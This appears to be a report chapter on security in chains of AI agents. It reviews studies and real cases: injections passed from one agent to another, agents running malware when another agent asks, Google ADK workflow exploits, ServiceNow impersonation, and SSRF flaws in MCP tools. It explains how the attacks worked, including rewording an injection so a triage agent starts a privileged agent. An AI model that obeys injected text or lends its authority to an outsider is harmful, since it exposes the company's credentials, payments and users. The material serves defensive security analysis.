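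An attack may begin before an agent has asked another agent to do anything, while it is reading the cards that describe other agents. According to Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), a malicious agent can hide instructions in its card, and a program that puts the card directly into its model's context exposes the model to them.

### Do models trust agents more than people?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* tested three ways of making agents run malware. The tests covered 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several that anyone can download.

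| Set-up | How the command arrived | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A user typed it to an agent with a terminal | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned retrieval | An agent with a terminal found it in a document while answering a user's question | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | One agent found it in a document and sent it to a second agent with a terminal | 18 of 18 (100%) |

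In the third set-up, the second agent never dealt with users or outside documents. Its only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions and return the result. The first agent then gave the user a correct answer, so the user had no sign that anything else had happened.

The researchers wrote six malicious prompts by combining three versions of the command with two persuasive messages. They ran each prompt up to three times, for at most 18 trials per model in each set-up. They counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware at least once.

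Under this rule, a model that fails once gets the same label as a model that fails every time, which makes high percentages likely. If a model has a 5% chance of running the malware in each trial, and the trials are independent, it has about a 60% chance of being labeled vulnerable after 18 trials. At 10% per trial, that chance is 85%.

The most effective single prompt in the third set-up worked in every attempt, while the most effective one for poisoned retrieval worked in 77.8% of attempts. So the 100% does not come only from giving each model many chances, and a request from another agent was probably the more effective route in this experiment.

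The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safeguards to them than to people. There is very little evidence for the comparison between people and agents. Only one model, Llama 4, resisted direct injection but ran the command when another agent requested it. Three models (Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) resisted poisoned retrieval but not the request from an agent. If each of those three had been equally likely to differ in either direction, all three would still have differed in the same direction a quarter of the time.

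The wording also differed between set-ups. In the first two, the model saw the command together with a message meant to trick it, while the second agent in the third received only the command. The researchers take this as evidence of trust, because the agent needed no persuading. But the persuasive message may itself have alerted the more resistant models, and a bare command looks more like normal work.

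The agents also had different jobs. An agent answering a question about a financial report has no reason to open a terminal, so a command in the document is out of place, whereas running such a command is normal for an agent whose whole job is to run commands for a colleague. In the direct test, five models ran the command even though they had identified it as malicious.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* suggests that a model which refuses a command in one setting may run it when it arrives as an assigned task. That is enough to worry the retailer, because the refund agent receives only assigned tasks. The paper does not establish that models trust agents more than people, because it did not isolate the effect of the sender. To do that, researchers would have to send the same bare command to the same agent, with the same instructions, and change only the sender.

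### A test on six agent roles

Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to cover the possible routes more systematically. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, their workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists 14 attack vectors, or ways for an injection to enter or move through a system.

| Route | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| User input | 3 |
| Tool results | 4 |
| Messages between agents | 4 |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 3 |

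Half of the vectors therefore involve traffic inside the system, which a check on incoming text would miss. In one example, a compliance agent reads a tool result that contains an instruction to approve all requests. It sends an approval to the orchestrator, which trusts the compliance agent and passes the approval on without checking it. The retailer could have the same failure if the case agent accepted another agent's claim that a supervisor had given approval.

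The vectors were tested on a system with six roles: orchestrator, retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. A reported 67% of the agents were vulnerable to at least one "scope violation", even with protective instructions in their system prompts.

The 67% represents four of six agents, so one more or one fewer vulnerable agent would have changed the result by 17 percentage points. If the six were a random sample of agents in general, a 95% confidence interval for the vulnerable share would run from about 22% to 96%. They all belonged to one system, so the uncertainty is even greater than this range suggests. The "at least one" measure also has the same drawback as before, because more attempts give each agent more chances to fail. The 67% shows that protective instructions were not enough for most roles in this system, but a company cannot use it to estimate what share of its own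 agents is vulnerable.

The success rates may rest on many more than six observations, which would make them more useful, but the abstract of *Beyond Single-Model Injection* does not give the number of attempts. Injections in tool results succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31.2% across all routes. For messages between agents, the abstract reports only that signing messages and recording their origin reduced successful injections by 91%. That could mean a fall from 50% to 4.5% or from 5% to 0.45%, which are very different risks.

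### What tests of current models measure

The injection rates given earlier for recent models, from the low rates for Claude Opus 5 to the much higher ones in *BrowseSafe++*, all come from attacks on a single agent. They do not measure what happens when that agent reports the injected text to another agent.

Recent work on injection often tests attacks that arrive in what an agent observes, rather than in a request from another agent. *MetaPI* (2026), for example, turns ordinary agent tasks into injection tests by finding the information the agent must read before it can act and planting the attack there, which makes the test demanding because the agent cannot do its task without reading the attack.

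*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to testing the first step in passing an injection between agents. The researchers took 100 injections from real web pages, presented each page in four formats and asked 13 models to summarise it, for a total of 5,200 runs. They checked by hand whether the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page, and whether it pointed out the injection.

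A model that always passes this test could still cause problems in a chain. Suppose the page contains a claim that a supervisor has approved a refund, and the model repeats it in an otherwise accurate summary. The model passes because it has not followed an instruction. But if it leaves out who made the claim, the next agent receives the dangerous third version from the retailer example. A low injection rate is therefore a poor guide to f, the probability that the first agent states the attacker's claim as fact.

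A useful test would place the same claim in a user's request, a tool result and a message from another agent, without changing the receiving agent's instructions. It would also measure how often the first agent omits the claim's source when passing it on. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026) argues that testing agents in such systems separately could miss how they behave together.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that models which reason before acting decide whether to follow an injection during that reasoning, not when they read it. The paper concludes that tests need repeated runs. If a company tries an attack on its chain once and it fails, that is weak evidence that the same attack would fail again.

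*The Troy Moment* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Sol on tasks they could not complete, and in some cases told them what other agents had done or showed them a forged authorisation. Fable did not accept other agents' behaviour as permission, Gemini treated it as a security matter, and Sol largely disregarded it. This is some evidence that current models do not simply copy their peers.

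Sol treated the forged authorisation differently, as a real conflict over who had authority. When the researchers also changed the tools available to the models, the change had the most effect in this case. The experiment did not measure injection rates, and hearing what another agent has done is a much weaker influence than receiving a task from it. The £900 line is closer to the forged authorisation, and it would reach the refund agent inside a task that the case agent is entitled to assign.

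## How an internal agent uses its authority for the wrong party

Once an injected claim reaches the refund agent, the attacker needs no authority of his own, because the refund agent has permission to pay and the payment service accepts its requests. The refund agent can then become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term is older than language models and comes from an accident with a compiler.

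### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from the late 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute.

1. The compiler could save debugging information to any file the customer named.
2. Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so the compiler recorded statistics in a file in a system directory.
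3. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.
4. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging information.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission, and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

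Hardy asks who was to blame and finds no faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that saved debugging information was correct when written, but became wrong when Tymshare later gave the compiler an extra permission for a different purpose.

The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could have blocked writes outside the customer's own directory, but customers sometimes had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have blocked writes to the billing file, but that file's directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added one.

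Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which one it meant to use when it asked to open a file. It needed Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging information. Tymshare added a way to choose, so that a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection.

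Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability both identifies a thing and gives its holder permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy had an interest in this remedy because he worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on the same principle, but his diagnosis is convincing regardless.

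### Whose authority the refund agent uses

The compiler had two authorities and no way to select between them, whereas the refund agent has only its own credentials for the payment service. Each payment request contains the refund agent's name, an amount and a card, but nothing that shows on whose behalf the agent is paying.

Tymshare's repair would not help here. If the refund agent switched to the customer's authority, it could never pay anyone, because customers have no access to the payment service. The retailer has a refund agent to do what customers can't do for themselves. The retailer therefore has to decide which payments the agent may make for a customer, and enforce that decision outside the model.

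Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes Google's demonstration of this problem, in which a customer with a $149 order tells an open-source returns agent to refund $10,000. Instructing the model never to refund more than the order's value would not set a firm limit, because an injection can get round the instruction. In Google's design, ordinary code between the agent and the systems it uses enforces transaction limits.

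The retailer could limit every refund to the price of the order and allow it to go only to the card used for the purchase. This would stop the £900 payment regardless of who requested it or what the ticket contained. It would not stop a £38 refund for a lid that was never cracked, but the retailer had already accepted that risk.

In Google's demonstration, each agent also signs the changes it writes to the database, so a later audit can detect tampering. But the signature shows only which agent wrote the change, not who influenced that agent. Signatures on messages between agents have the same limit.

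### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the confused deputy as a condition on permissions. They write R for a set of pairs, where (a, b) is in R if a has permission to access or influence b. The attack occurs when an agent accesses a target and both of these are true:

(user, target) ∉ R

(agent, target) ∈ R

The user here is the authenticated person who started the task. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, and it runs the query. It should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

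The condition is practical because a program can check it by looking up two permissions, without interpreting any text. In some cases, though, it gives unhelpful answers.

| Case | May the user access the target? | May the agent? | Who supplied the instruction? | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for all salaries | No | Yes | The employee | Yes |
| A customer gets an honest £38 refund | No | Yes | The customer | Yes |
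| A customer's extra line gets him £900 | No | Yes | The customer | Yes |
| A ServiceNow administrator's agent copies a confidential ticket | Yes | Yes | The author of another ticket | No |

The condition can't distinguish the honest refund from the fraudulent one, because no customer has access to the payment service. Treating the case agent as the user doesn't help, because the case agent is allowed to request refunds, so the condition would then be false for both payments.

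A finer set of permissions would separate them. R could include this customer's right to receive up to £38 on order 4471, paid to the original card. But the retailer would then have to work out every such right before the condition was useful, and the result would be the same limit on refunds in a different notation.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework deals with one agent acting for one authenticated user. They leave open how authority should pass when one agent delegates a task to another, which is the retailer's main difficulty.

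### When the user has the right but someone else gives the instruction

The ServiceNow row shows what the condition misses under prompt injection. In AppOmni's test, the agents acted with the permissions of an administrator who was allowed to read the confidential ticket, but they followed an instruction from a user who was not allowed to read it. A stricter check of the administrator's permissions would not have prevented this.

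Siu and colleagues cover this case with a different property, source authorisation, which means that the agent carries out instructions only from authenticated sources. Checking it takes three functions:

- I takes an action and finds the inputs that served as instructions for it.
- L takes an input and finds the sources it came from.
- H takes an action and judges whether it serves the user's task, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

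An indirect prompt injection occurs when at least one source of an instruction is not authenticated and the instruction does not serve the user's task. The second condition is needed because people often want an agent to follow outside text. If a user asks for help with a recipe from a website, the line about baking at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source but serves the task, so it is not an injection.

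The ServiceNow attack meets this definition because copying one ticket into another does not help categorise either. An attacker can fall outside the definition by asking for something that fits the task. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Completing the purchase serves the task, so H = 1. The researchers call this a violation, because only the user should choose the card, but their definition of injection excludes it.

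Their overall definition of a secure action has a related gap. One clause requires H = 1, and another requires each instruction either to have an authenticated source or to satisfy H = 1. Any action that passes the first clause also passes the second, so the source of the instruction makes no difference. A further clause, on data flows, could still classify the card example as insecure if R forbids the recipe page from supplying data to the payment tool.

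This matters to the retailer because a £900 refund can easily look like a reasonable way to settle a complaint, especially when the ticket mentions a supervisor's approval. The source of an instruction matters most when the action looks reasonable. Banning all data from customers would be too strict, since they have to supply the order number and the reason for the refund. The retailer would need a rule for each field. For example, a customer may supply the order number but not the amount or the card.

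Nobody yet has reliable versions of I and L. Siu and colleagues say that finding the input that caused an action is an open problem, and that current methods only roughly approximate it. In a chain, L would also have to trace a claim back through every agent that rephrased it. In their cooking example, the agent counts as the source of a question it writes. If the retailer applied the same rule to the support agent's summary, the customer would no longer count as a source after the first handover.

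Agents can also be wrong about what R contains. In another of the paper's examples, a malicious document adds a false note to an agent's memory that a user called Alice has temporary administrator privileges, and the agent later gives her access to a database. Alice's actual permissions never changed, so the database would have refused her if it had checked them directly. A payment service could likewise check whether a payment was approved instead of relying on the ticket.

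### A public agent with a collaborator's account

Companies often protect a powerful agent by letting only certain accounts start it. In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported a case where such a check failed at Google. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) examined google/adk-python, the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents.

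The repository is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Google's maintainers decide which changes to merge. GitHub also runs workflows, automated jobs that start when something happens in the repository, such as a new comment.

Google used two kinds of agent in these workflows. A triage agent read pull requests from the public and could do little more than label and comment on them. A more powerful agent, based on Gemini, started only when a trusted person, such as a member or collaborator, began a comment by addressing it. The rest of the comment became its prompt.

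The triage agent, however, posted its comments through adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status. The Gemini agent's access check covered only the account that posted a comment. An outsider who could get the triage agent to begin a comment with the right text could therefore start the Gemini agent and write its prompt. Lisichkin wrote in a summary for the security conference DEF CON that control over an agent's comments had looked "almost boring" at first.

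By default, GitHub prevents one workflow from starting another like this. It gives each job a temporary token, and actions the job takes with that token don't start new workflows, except for two kinds of event. GitHub says the rule is meant to prevent accidental loops, and that developers who want one workflow to start another can instead use a personal access token, a credential tied to a user account. Google had given adk-bot a personal access token, so the agent's comments had a collaborator's status and could start workflows.

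Lisichkin tested the idea in his own copy of the set-up, with one of his accounts in place of adk-bot. The triage agent at first ignored his injection, because its instructions were to apply the repository's contributor guidelines. He then reworded the injection so that calling the Gemini agent looked like a step in those guidelines. The triage agent posted the comment, and the Gemini agent started and listed its tools.

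He gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how reliably. There is also some evidence from the real repository, where another researcher had already made Google's triage agent post text of his choosing, although he had not used it to start a second agent.

The Gemini agent had more power than its designers seem to have intended. They had connected it to a limited set of GitHub functions, but its settings did not restrict its built-in tools, so it could also run commands on the machine and read the job's temporary token. With that token, it could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews, but it could not change the code.

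Lisichkin describes how an attacker might use this. The attacker opens a pull request that mixes a real improvement with malicious code, waits for a collaborator to assign a reviewer, and then opens a second pull request containing the injection. The Gemini agent rewrites the discussion of the malicious change to make it look as if the collaborator asked for an automated review and the review approved the code.

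A maintainer would still have had to merge the change. Google gave this as its reason for paying no reward, since its scheme excludes attacks that depend on deceiving a person. It did credit the finding and make the repository more secure. The need for a maintainer's approval was a real obstacle, but a weaker one than it sounds, because the attacker could falsify the record the maintainer would use to decide.

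### From a public issue to the repository's credentials

Around the time of that first report, Google added a new coding agent to the repository, with two workflows to run it. Whenever someone opened an issue, the issue-analyze workflow ran and posted an analysis. The other workflow, issue-fix, wrote code to solve the problem and opened a pull request, but only after an owner, member or collaborator posted a certain command. Lisichkin found a more serious attack through these workflows.

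1. An outsider opens an issue that contains an injection.
2. The issue-analyze agent reads it and is free to comment as adk-bot. The injection leads it to post the command.
3. The check on issue-fix sees a collaborator's account and lets the workflow start.
4. The issue-fix agent fetches the issue, including the outsider's original text.
5. The injection leads this agent to run the outsider's code on a machine that holds adk-bot's access token, a Google API key and a credential for Google Cloud.

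The outsider has an easier task here than in the retailer's chain. The refund agent sees only what other agents have written, so an injection reaches it only if their summaries include it. The issue-fix agent reads the original text itself, and the first agent only has to pass on a short command.

Google had tried to limit the coding agent with a filter that accepted only commands beginning with the name of one of two programs. But one of those programs can start others, and the filter did not cover the agent's ability to write files. Tymshare would have had a similar problem with a list of forbidden file names. Either kind of list protects a system only if whoever wrote it has foreseen everything that can be done with the programs or files it still allows.

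Pillar demonstrated that it could run its own code and steal adk-bot's token. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026) compared Pillar's report with public records, which leave the possible damage uncertain. The issue-fix workflow declared write access to the repository's code, but this applied to the job's temporary token, and the job used adk-bot's personal token instead.

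The scope of the personal token is not public. Lisichkin accepts that its permissions may have been narrow and that there is no evidence it could push code to the main branch, although he calls the token "broadly scoped" in his report's timeline. Google told him the cloud credential gave access to Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project dedicated to managing GitHub. It also said code goes through a further internal import and review before it reaches Google's codebase.

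The Hacker News asked Pillar where it ran these demonstrations but had not received an answer by publication. The public accounts are clear that the pull-request attack was run on a lab copy, but less clear about where this attack was run.

It is also unclear how much the second agent added. Both workflows ran the same script, and The Hacker News reports that issue-analyze received the same three credentials as issue-fix. An attacker who could run code through the issue-analyze agent might have stolen the credentials without starting the other agent. If so, Google reserved code fixes for trusted people but gave the credentials to an agent that anyone could write to. The pull-request attack is a clearer example of one agent misusing another's authority, though less was at stake.

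Google deleted the two workflows and a related one in a patch dated 9 June 2026, four days after Pillar reported the problem. Google had not yet decided on a reward for this report when Pillar published. The fault was in the repository's automation, so developers who had installed the kit did not have to fix anything.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used either attack maliciously. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, a machine-written database entry, classifies the case as an incident with demonstrated harm, but the only demonstrations on record are the researchers' own. Other people had tried injections in the repository, however, and Lisichkin sent Google a log of their attempts.

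### Was this the first case?

Pillar calls its finding the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The Hacker News (2025) had reported AppOmni's work on ServiceNow nine months earlier. In that case, too, text from a person with few privileges led one agent to bring in a more powerful one.

Pillar's claim holds only if a flaw in one live repository counts as a flaw in production and a flaw in the default settings of a widely used product does not. Pillar could defend this distinction by replying that it found its flaw in a live repository, while AppOmni attacked agents it had set up itself. But Pillar also tested the pull-request attack in a copy, and AppOmni used agents and default settings that ServiceNow supplied to its customers.

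The cases differ in how the stronger agent came to act. ServiceNow designed its agents to find and recruit one another, and did not intend to stop the agent that read tickets from doing so. Google had put a check in front of its stronger agents to keep strangers away, but the public agent's account passed it. Pillar's report is therefore better evidence about such checks.

### BodySnatcher: a false identity and a powerful agent

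An account check can also fail because the sender is impersonating someone else. In ServiceNow, a shared secret and an email address were enough for an outsider to impersonate any user. AppOmni named this flaw BodySnatcher, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. In January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the record that listed no exploitation.

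The authentication error was an ordinary one that programmers have also made in software without AI. AppOmni calls the risk from this error alone "relatively minimal". ServiceNow's older chatbot could follow only the conversation paths a developer had defined. At a company that offered live support, an attacker could have messaged a support worker in an administrator's name to ask for a new account. But the reply would have gone to a fixed address the attacker did not control, so he could not have answered any questions.

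The agents made the same error much more dangerous.

| | Authentication error alone | Authentication error with agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can start | Fixed conversations, or a message to a support worker | Any active agent that the impersonated user may run |
| Who has to be deceived | A support worker | Nobody |
| What happens when the attacker can't see replies | He can't hold a conversation | The agent can still finish the task |
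| Worst result shown | A phishing message | A new administrator account |

The demonstration depended on an agent that accepted instructions in plain language and could create records in any table. The attacker needed it to create a user and then give that user the administrator role. Assigning the role requires the new user's ID, which the attacker could not see. AppOmni put both steps into one request, so the agent received the ID when it created the user and could use it in the next step. A developer would have had to write that sequence into a conventional program in advance.

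In the MITRE record, ServiceNow describes only the impersonation and says that the attacker could do whatever the impersonated user was entitled to do. But the same record classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, not as faulty authentication. Both descriptions are fair, because the attacker needed the false identity to reach the agent and could have done little with that identity if the agent had not been there.

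AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from an authenticator app, before ServiceNow links an outside sender to a user's account. This would have stopped the attack at its first step. AppOmni also recommends reviewing every new agent and removing unused ones.

### What an account check can establish

The account that posted the comments really was adk-bot, and nobody had stolen its password or token, so a second proof of identity would not have helped Google. The check correctly identified the sender, but it could not show that a trusted person wanted the privileged agent to run.

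A company that draws that conclusion from an account must also assume that only trusted people control what the account sends. That is usually true of an employee's account, but it stops being true of an agent's account as soon as the agent reads text from strangers.

A company can break this assumption without changing the check. A rule that lets any collaborator start a workflow is reasonable while all the collaborators are people, but becomes unsafe when someone gives an agent a collaborator's account. Hardy's compiler went wrong in much the same way, since its permissions grew while its code didn't change. Reviewing each component only at installation will therefore miss the problem. The company also has to review every check that trusts an account whenever it gives that account to an agent or changes what the agent reads.

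Pillar recommends giving agents their own identities, with narrower tokens and fewer tools, and starting privileged agents only on a signal that untrusted text cannot produce. With separate identities, Google's check could have accepted people and refused agents. But a separate identity gives no protection if the check still accepts it. The retailer's four agents already have separate credentials, and the refund agent must accept tasks from the case agent for the service to work.

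The retailer therefore needs a separate signal for unusual payments. The payment service could refuse any refund outside the normal limits unless it finds an approval in a database that only supervisors can write to. A customer could still get the words "supervisor approved" into a ticket, but no agent could add an approval to the database.

This protects the approval, but not the information behind it. A supervisor who reads only the case agent's ticket may approve the £900 because of the same false claim that misled the agents, just as Google's maintainer might have trusted a falsified review. He would be more likely to notice the false claim if the approval screen also showed the customer's original message.

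## How agents reach internal services, and the network limits that stop them

An outsider can exploit an agent's network access as well as its credentials. Many internal services answer any request that comes from inside the company's network, because their owners rely on a firewall to keep strangers out. The programs that run an agent's tools often sit behind that firewall. If an outsider can influence which address such a program contacts, he can use it to reach internal services without getting through the firewall himself.

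Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack that makes a server send a network request to an address the attacker could not reach directly. It is a confused deputy attack in which the attacker borrows the authority that comes with the server's position on the network. Web applications had this problem long before agents did. In an agent chain, a language model fills in the address, often after reading text from a stranger.

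### A link in a complaint

Suppose the retailer lets customers prove damage by sending a link to a photo. It gives the support agent a tool that fetches the content at a web address, and runs the tool's MCP server in its own cloud network.

1. A stranger reports a cracked lid on the contact form and adds a link to a "photo". The link is really the address of an internal stock system.
2. The support agent's model reads the message and writes a tool call with that address as the input.
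3. The MCP server sends the request from inside the network.
4. The stock system sees a request from a machine it accepts, and answers.
5. The MCP server returns the answer to the support agent, which may repeat it in its reply to the customer.

The message contains no hidden instruction, and the tool is meant to fetch links from customers, so a model that resisted every prompt injection could still make this call. An injection gives the attacker more freedom because it can lead the agent to use the tool when the task doesn't call for it. The attacker may not need the last step either, since some internal services change something as soon as they receive a request.

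Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, explains why neither side checks the address. The application that runs the agent trusts the MCP server to limit what its tools can do, and the server trusts the application to send vetted inputs. But the model wrote those inputs, and outside text can influence the model. Syed therefore recommends that servers treat every tool input as untrusted.

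He lists three kinds of target:

- The cloud metadata service, which gives a cloud machine information about itself and can include credentials for the company's cloud account.
- Services on the internal network that the public internet cannot reach.
- Programs that accept connections only from the machine they run on.

The metadata service is probably the most valuable of these, because the attacker may get a credential he can reuse elsewhere.

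If the support agent has no fetching tool but copies the link into its request, an agent further along the chain may still fetch it. A complete reachability graph therefore has an arrow from each tool server to every address it can contact, including addresses nobody meant it to use.

An obvious fix is for the server to check each address first and refuse any inside the network. Syed describes two ways to make the server contact a different address from the one it checked. In DNS rebinding, the attacker supplies a host name they control. They return a public address when the server looks up the name to check it, then an internal address when the server looks it up again to connect. In a redirect, a permitted website responds to the server's request by sending it to a forbidden address.

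### Three flaws in Google's MCP Toolbox

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases is an open-source MCP server that connects agents to databases, as ScyllaDB's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* explains. Developers list the tools in a configuration file. Some tools call other services over the web. For these, MCP Toolbox's *HTTP Source* shows how to configure a base address and a secret key that the server adds to each request. The model can fill in part of the address, such as a customer number, without having the key in its context.

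This is a sensible arrangement, but in June and July 2026 Google published three flaws in how the Toolbox made its requests.

| Flaw | What the Toolbox did wrong | Google's severity score | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-11720 | Let a tool reach other paths on the same host with its credentials | 9.3 (critical) | All before 1.3.0 | Version 1.3.0, pull request 3218 |
| CVE-2026-16481 | Sent an access token to any address supplied | 8.4 (high) | 0.19.1 to 1.4.0 | Pull request 3453 |
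| CVE-2026-14540 | Followed redirects without checking the destination | 8.0 (high) | 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | Pull request 3448 |

The path flaw arose because the Toolbox checked that the caller's input left the host name unchanged, and only afterwards resolved any "../" in the address, which means "go up one level". CVE's *Path Traversal in googleapis/mcp-toolbox HTTP Tool URL Builder* (2026) gives the example of a tool restricted to addresses beginning with /api/v1/users/, where the caller supplies only the user's ID. An input with enough "../" sequences could leave the user records and reach another path, such as /admin/secrets. The service receiving the request would normally accept it, because it came from a familiar client with valid credentials.

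The redirect flaw let the attacker send requests to hosts other than the permitted one. According to CVE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the Toolbox cleaned up the caller's input but had no rule for redirects and did not check an IP address before contacting it. The attacker needed an input that made the permitted service answer with a redirect. Some websites have a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains, and one such page on a permitted host would have been enough.

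In the third flaw, the harmful request left the company's network. A tool for a health records service accepted the address of the next page of results as an input, never checked it, and attached an access token to the request regardless of its destination. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) explains that an attacker could supply the address of his own server directly or insert it into the data that the program followed from page to page. His server would then receive a token belonging to the user or to the Toolbox's service account, depending on the configuration. The service account's token might give access to patient records and other Google Cloud services.

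The scores do not show which flaw is worst. Google gave the path and redirect flaws the same rating on every basic measure. The redirect flaw scores 1.3 points lower only because Google also recorded that nobody had reported an exploit for it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-16481* rates the token flaw at 6.0, well below Google's 8.4. CISA listed no exploitation of the path flaw or the redirect flaw, but it made each assessment on the day the flaw became public, so this is weak evidence about later exploitation.

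Halo Security's *Path Traversal in googleapis/mcp-toolbox HTTP Tool URL Builder* rates the Toolbox 1 out of 5 for how likely it is to be exposed to the public. That may be right about the server itself, but a stranger who can write to an agent that uses the Toolbox can reach it through the agent. A company that at first patched only its public-facing software would leave that route open.

The fixes arrived at different times. The release notes in *googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026) list the path fix under 21 May, more than five weeks before Google published the flaw. That version and the next one still had the other two flaws. The records for those two flaws list 1.4.0 as the last affected version, which implies that 1.5.0 is safe, but they link to code changes and don't list a fixed release.

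Other MCP software has had the same kinds of faults. FastMCP, another tool for building MCP servers, also put inputs into an address before resolving the dots, as GCVE's *GHSA-VV7Q-7JX5-F767* (2026) describes. GitLab lists a request forgery flaw in a security library for MCP clients. Syed cites public reports about a server that fetches web pages and another that controls a browser. The browser case is worse in one respect, because the user may already be logged in to sites there.

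These mistakes all occur in software without language models too, and programmers know how to prevent them. They matter more in an agent chain because the input can come from someone the server's developer never expected to supply it.

### Protocol pivoting

Syed's document also describes an attack across several protocols, which he calls "protocol pivoting". It has four steps.

1. An injected instruction enters material that an agent with MCP tools reads.
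2. The agent calls an MCP tool against an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to another agent, which "inherits the originating agent's trust".
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

If the retailer added a purchasing agent, for example, a line in a complaint might lead the support agent to look up wholesale prices and ask the purchasing agent for 500 replacement kettles. The purchasing agent would then agree terms with a supplier's agent. The supplier would see an order from the retailer, with nothing to connect it to the contact form.

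Syed reasonably argues that defences which treat each protocol separately do not address this movement. The MCP server's log would show a price lookup, the A2A log a purchase request and the supplier's log an order, and each could look normal. To find the cause, an investigator would have to join the three records, but the protocols may use different identifiers for the same task.

Still, protocol pivoting looks like prompt injection over more hops, combined with the confused deputy problem. The four steps don't require different protocols, since the same complaint could lead to the same order if the retailer connected all its agents over MCP. Showing that pivoting is a new class of attack would require an example that works because the protocol changes, perhaps one where the first protocol carries a restriction that the next one drops. Syed gives no such example and leaves the subject for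 further analysis.

The third step also assumes too much. The receiving agent inherits the sender's trust only if its developers let it, and they could instead require a credential limited to one task. The pattern is more useful as a list of places to check, since the record of who asked for what can get lost at any change of protocol.

The document has little authority. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Syed is the only author, and no IETF working group has adopted the draft. It is still at its first version, which has an expiry date of 3 December 2026.

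The draft also describes mcp-safeguard, a scanner Syed wrote to find these flaws in running servers. To test for request forgery, the scanner asks a server to fetch a harmless outside page, then a page that redirects to a forbidden address, then the metadata service directly. Syed validated it only on small servers built to contain the flaws, and leaves testing on production systems to future work. The scanner may therefore miss real flaws or raise false alarms. Syed warns about DNS rebinding, but his description of the test includes no probe for it.

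His warning about redirects has some outside support. CVE credits the discovery of the Toolbox's redirect flaw to Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who appears to be the same person. If so, he had found at least one flaw of this kind in a widely available product, although the record does not show whether he used the scanner.

Syed's claim in the draft that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements is wrong, or at least too broad. An issue on GitHub quotes a rule from the specification that servers must validate the Origin header, which shows which website a browser's request came from. The rule protects against a different use of DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website reaches an MCP server on the visitor's own computer. It would be fairer to say that the specification's requirements leave much of the checking of outgoing requests to each developer.

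### Four failures that NVIDIA's testers kept finding

The Toolbox flaws come from one product, and the draft is mostly argument. Broader evidence comes from NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. In July 2026 it published *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, based on six months of testing that covered simple coding tools as well as assistants that run all the time. When the testers managed to exploit an agent, they usually found the same four failures:

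- Nothing restricted who could use the agent.
- The agent's tools let it run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited the agent's outbound network connections.
- The agent could read passwords, keys or other secrets in plain text.

In the first and most common case, several agents held one employee's credentials but answered anybody on the internal network, so the testers could use those credentials and often copy them. In an agent chain, another agent may get in this way.

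The second failure makes the others worse because an agent that can run commands can look for secrets on its machine, open connections and change files. Removing the command tool may not be enough. If the agent can still write files, an attacker may get it to change a configuration file that another program later executes.

NVIDIA gives no figures for how many agents it tested, how many it exploited or how often each failure occurred. Most were agents that people talk to through a chat service. NVIDIA also promotes its own sandbox product as one of the remedies. The findings are good evidence that skilled testers can exploit these weaknesses in working systems, but they don't show how common the weaknesses are elsewhere.

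### Limits that work outside the model

A prompt injection can bypass an instruction in the system prompt, so the red team recommends controls that the model cannot change, such as firewall rules.

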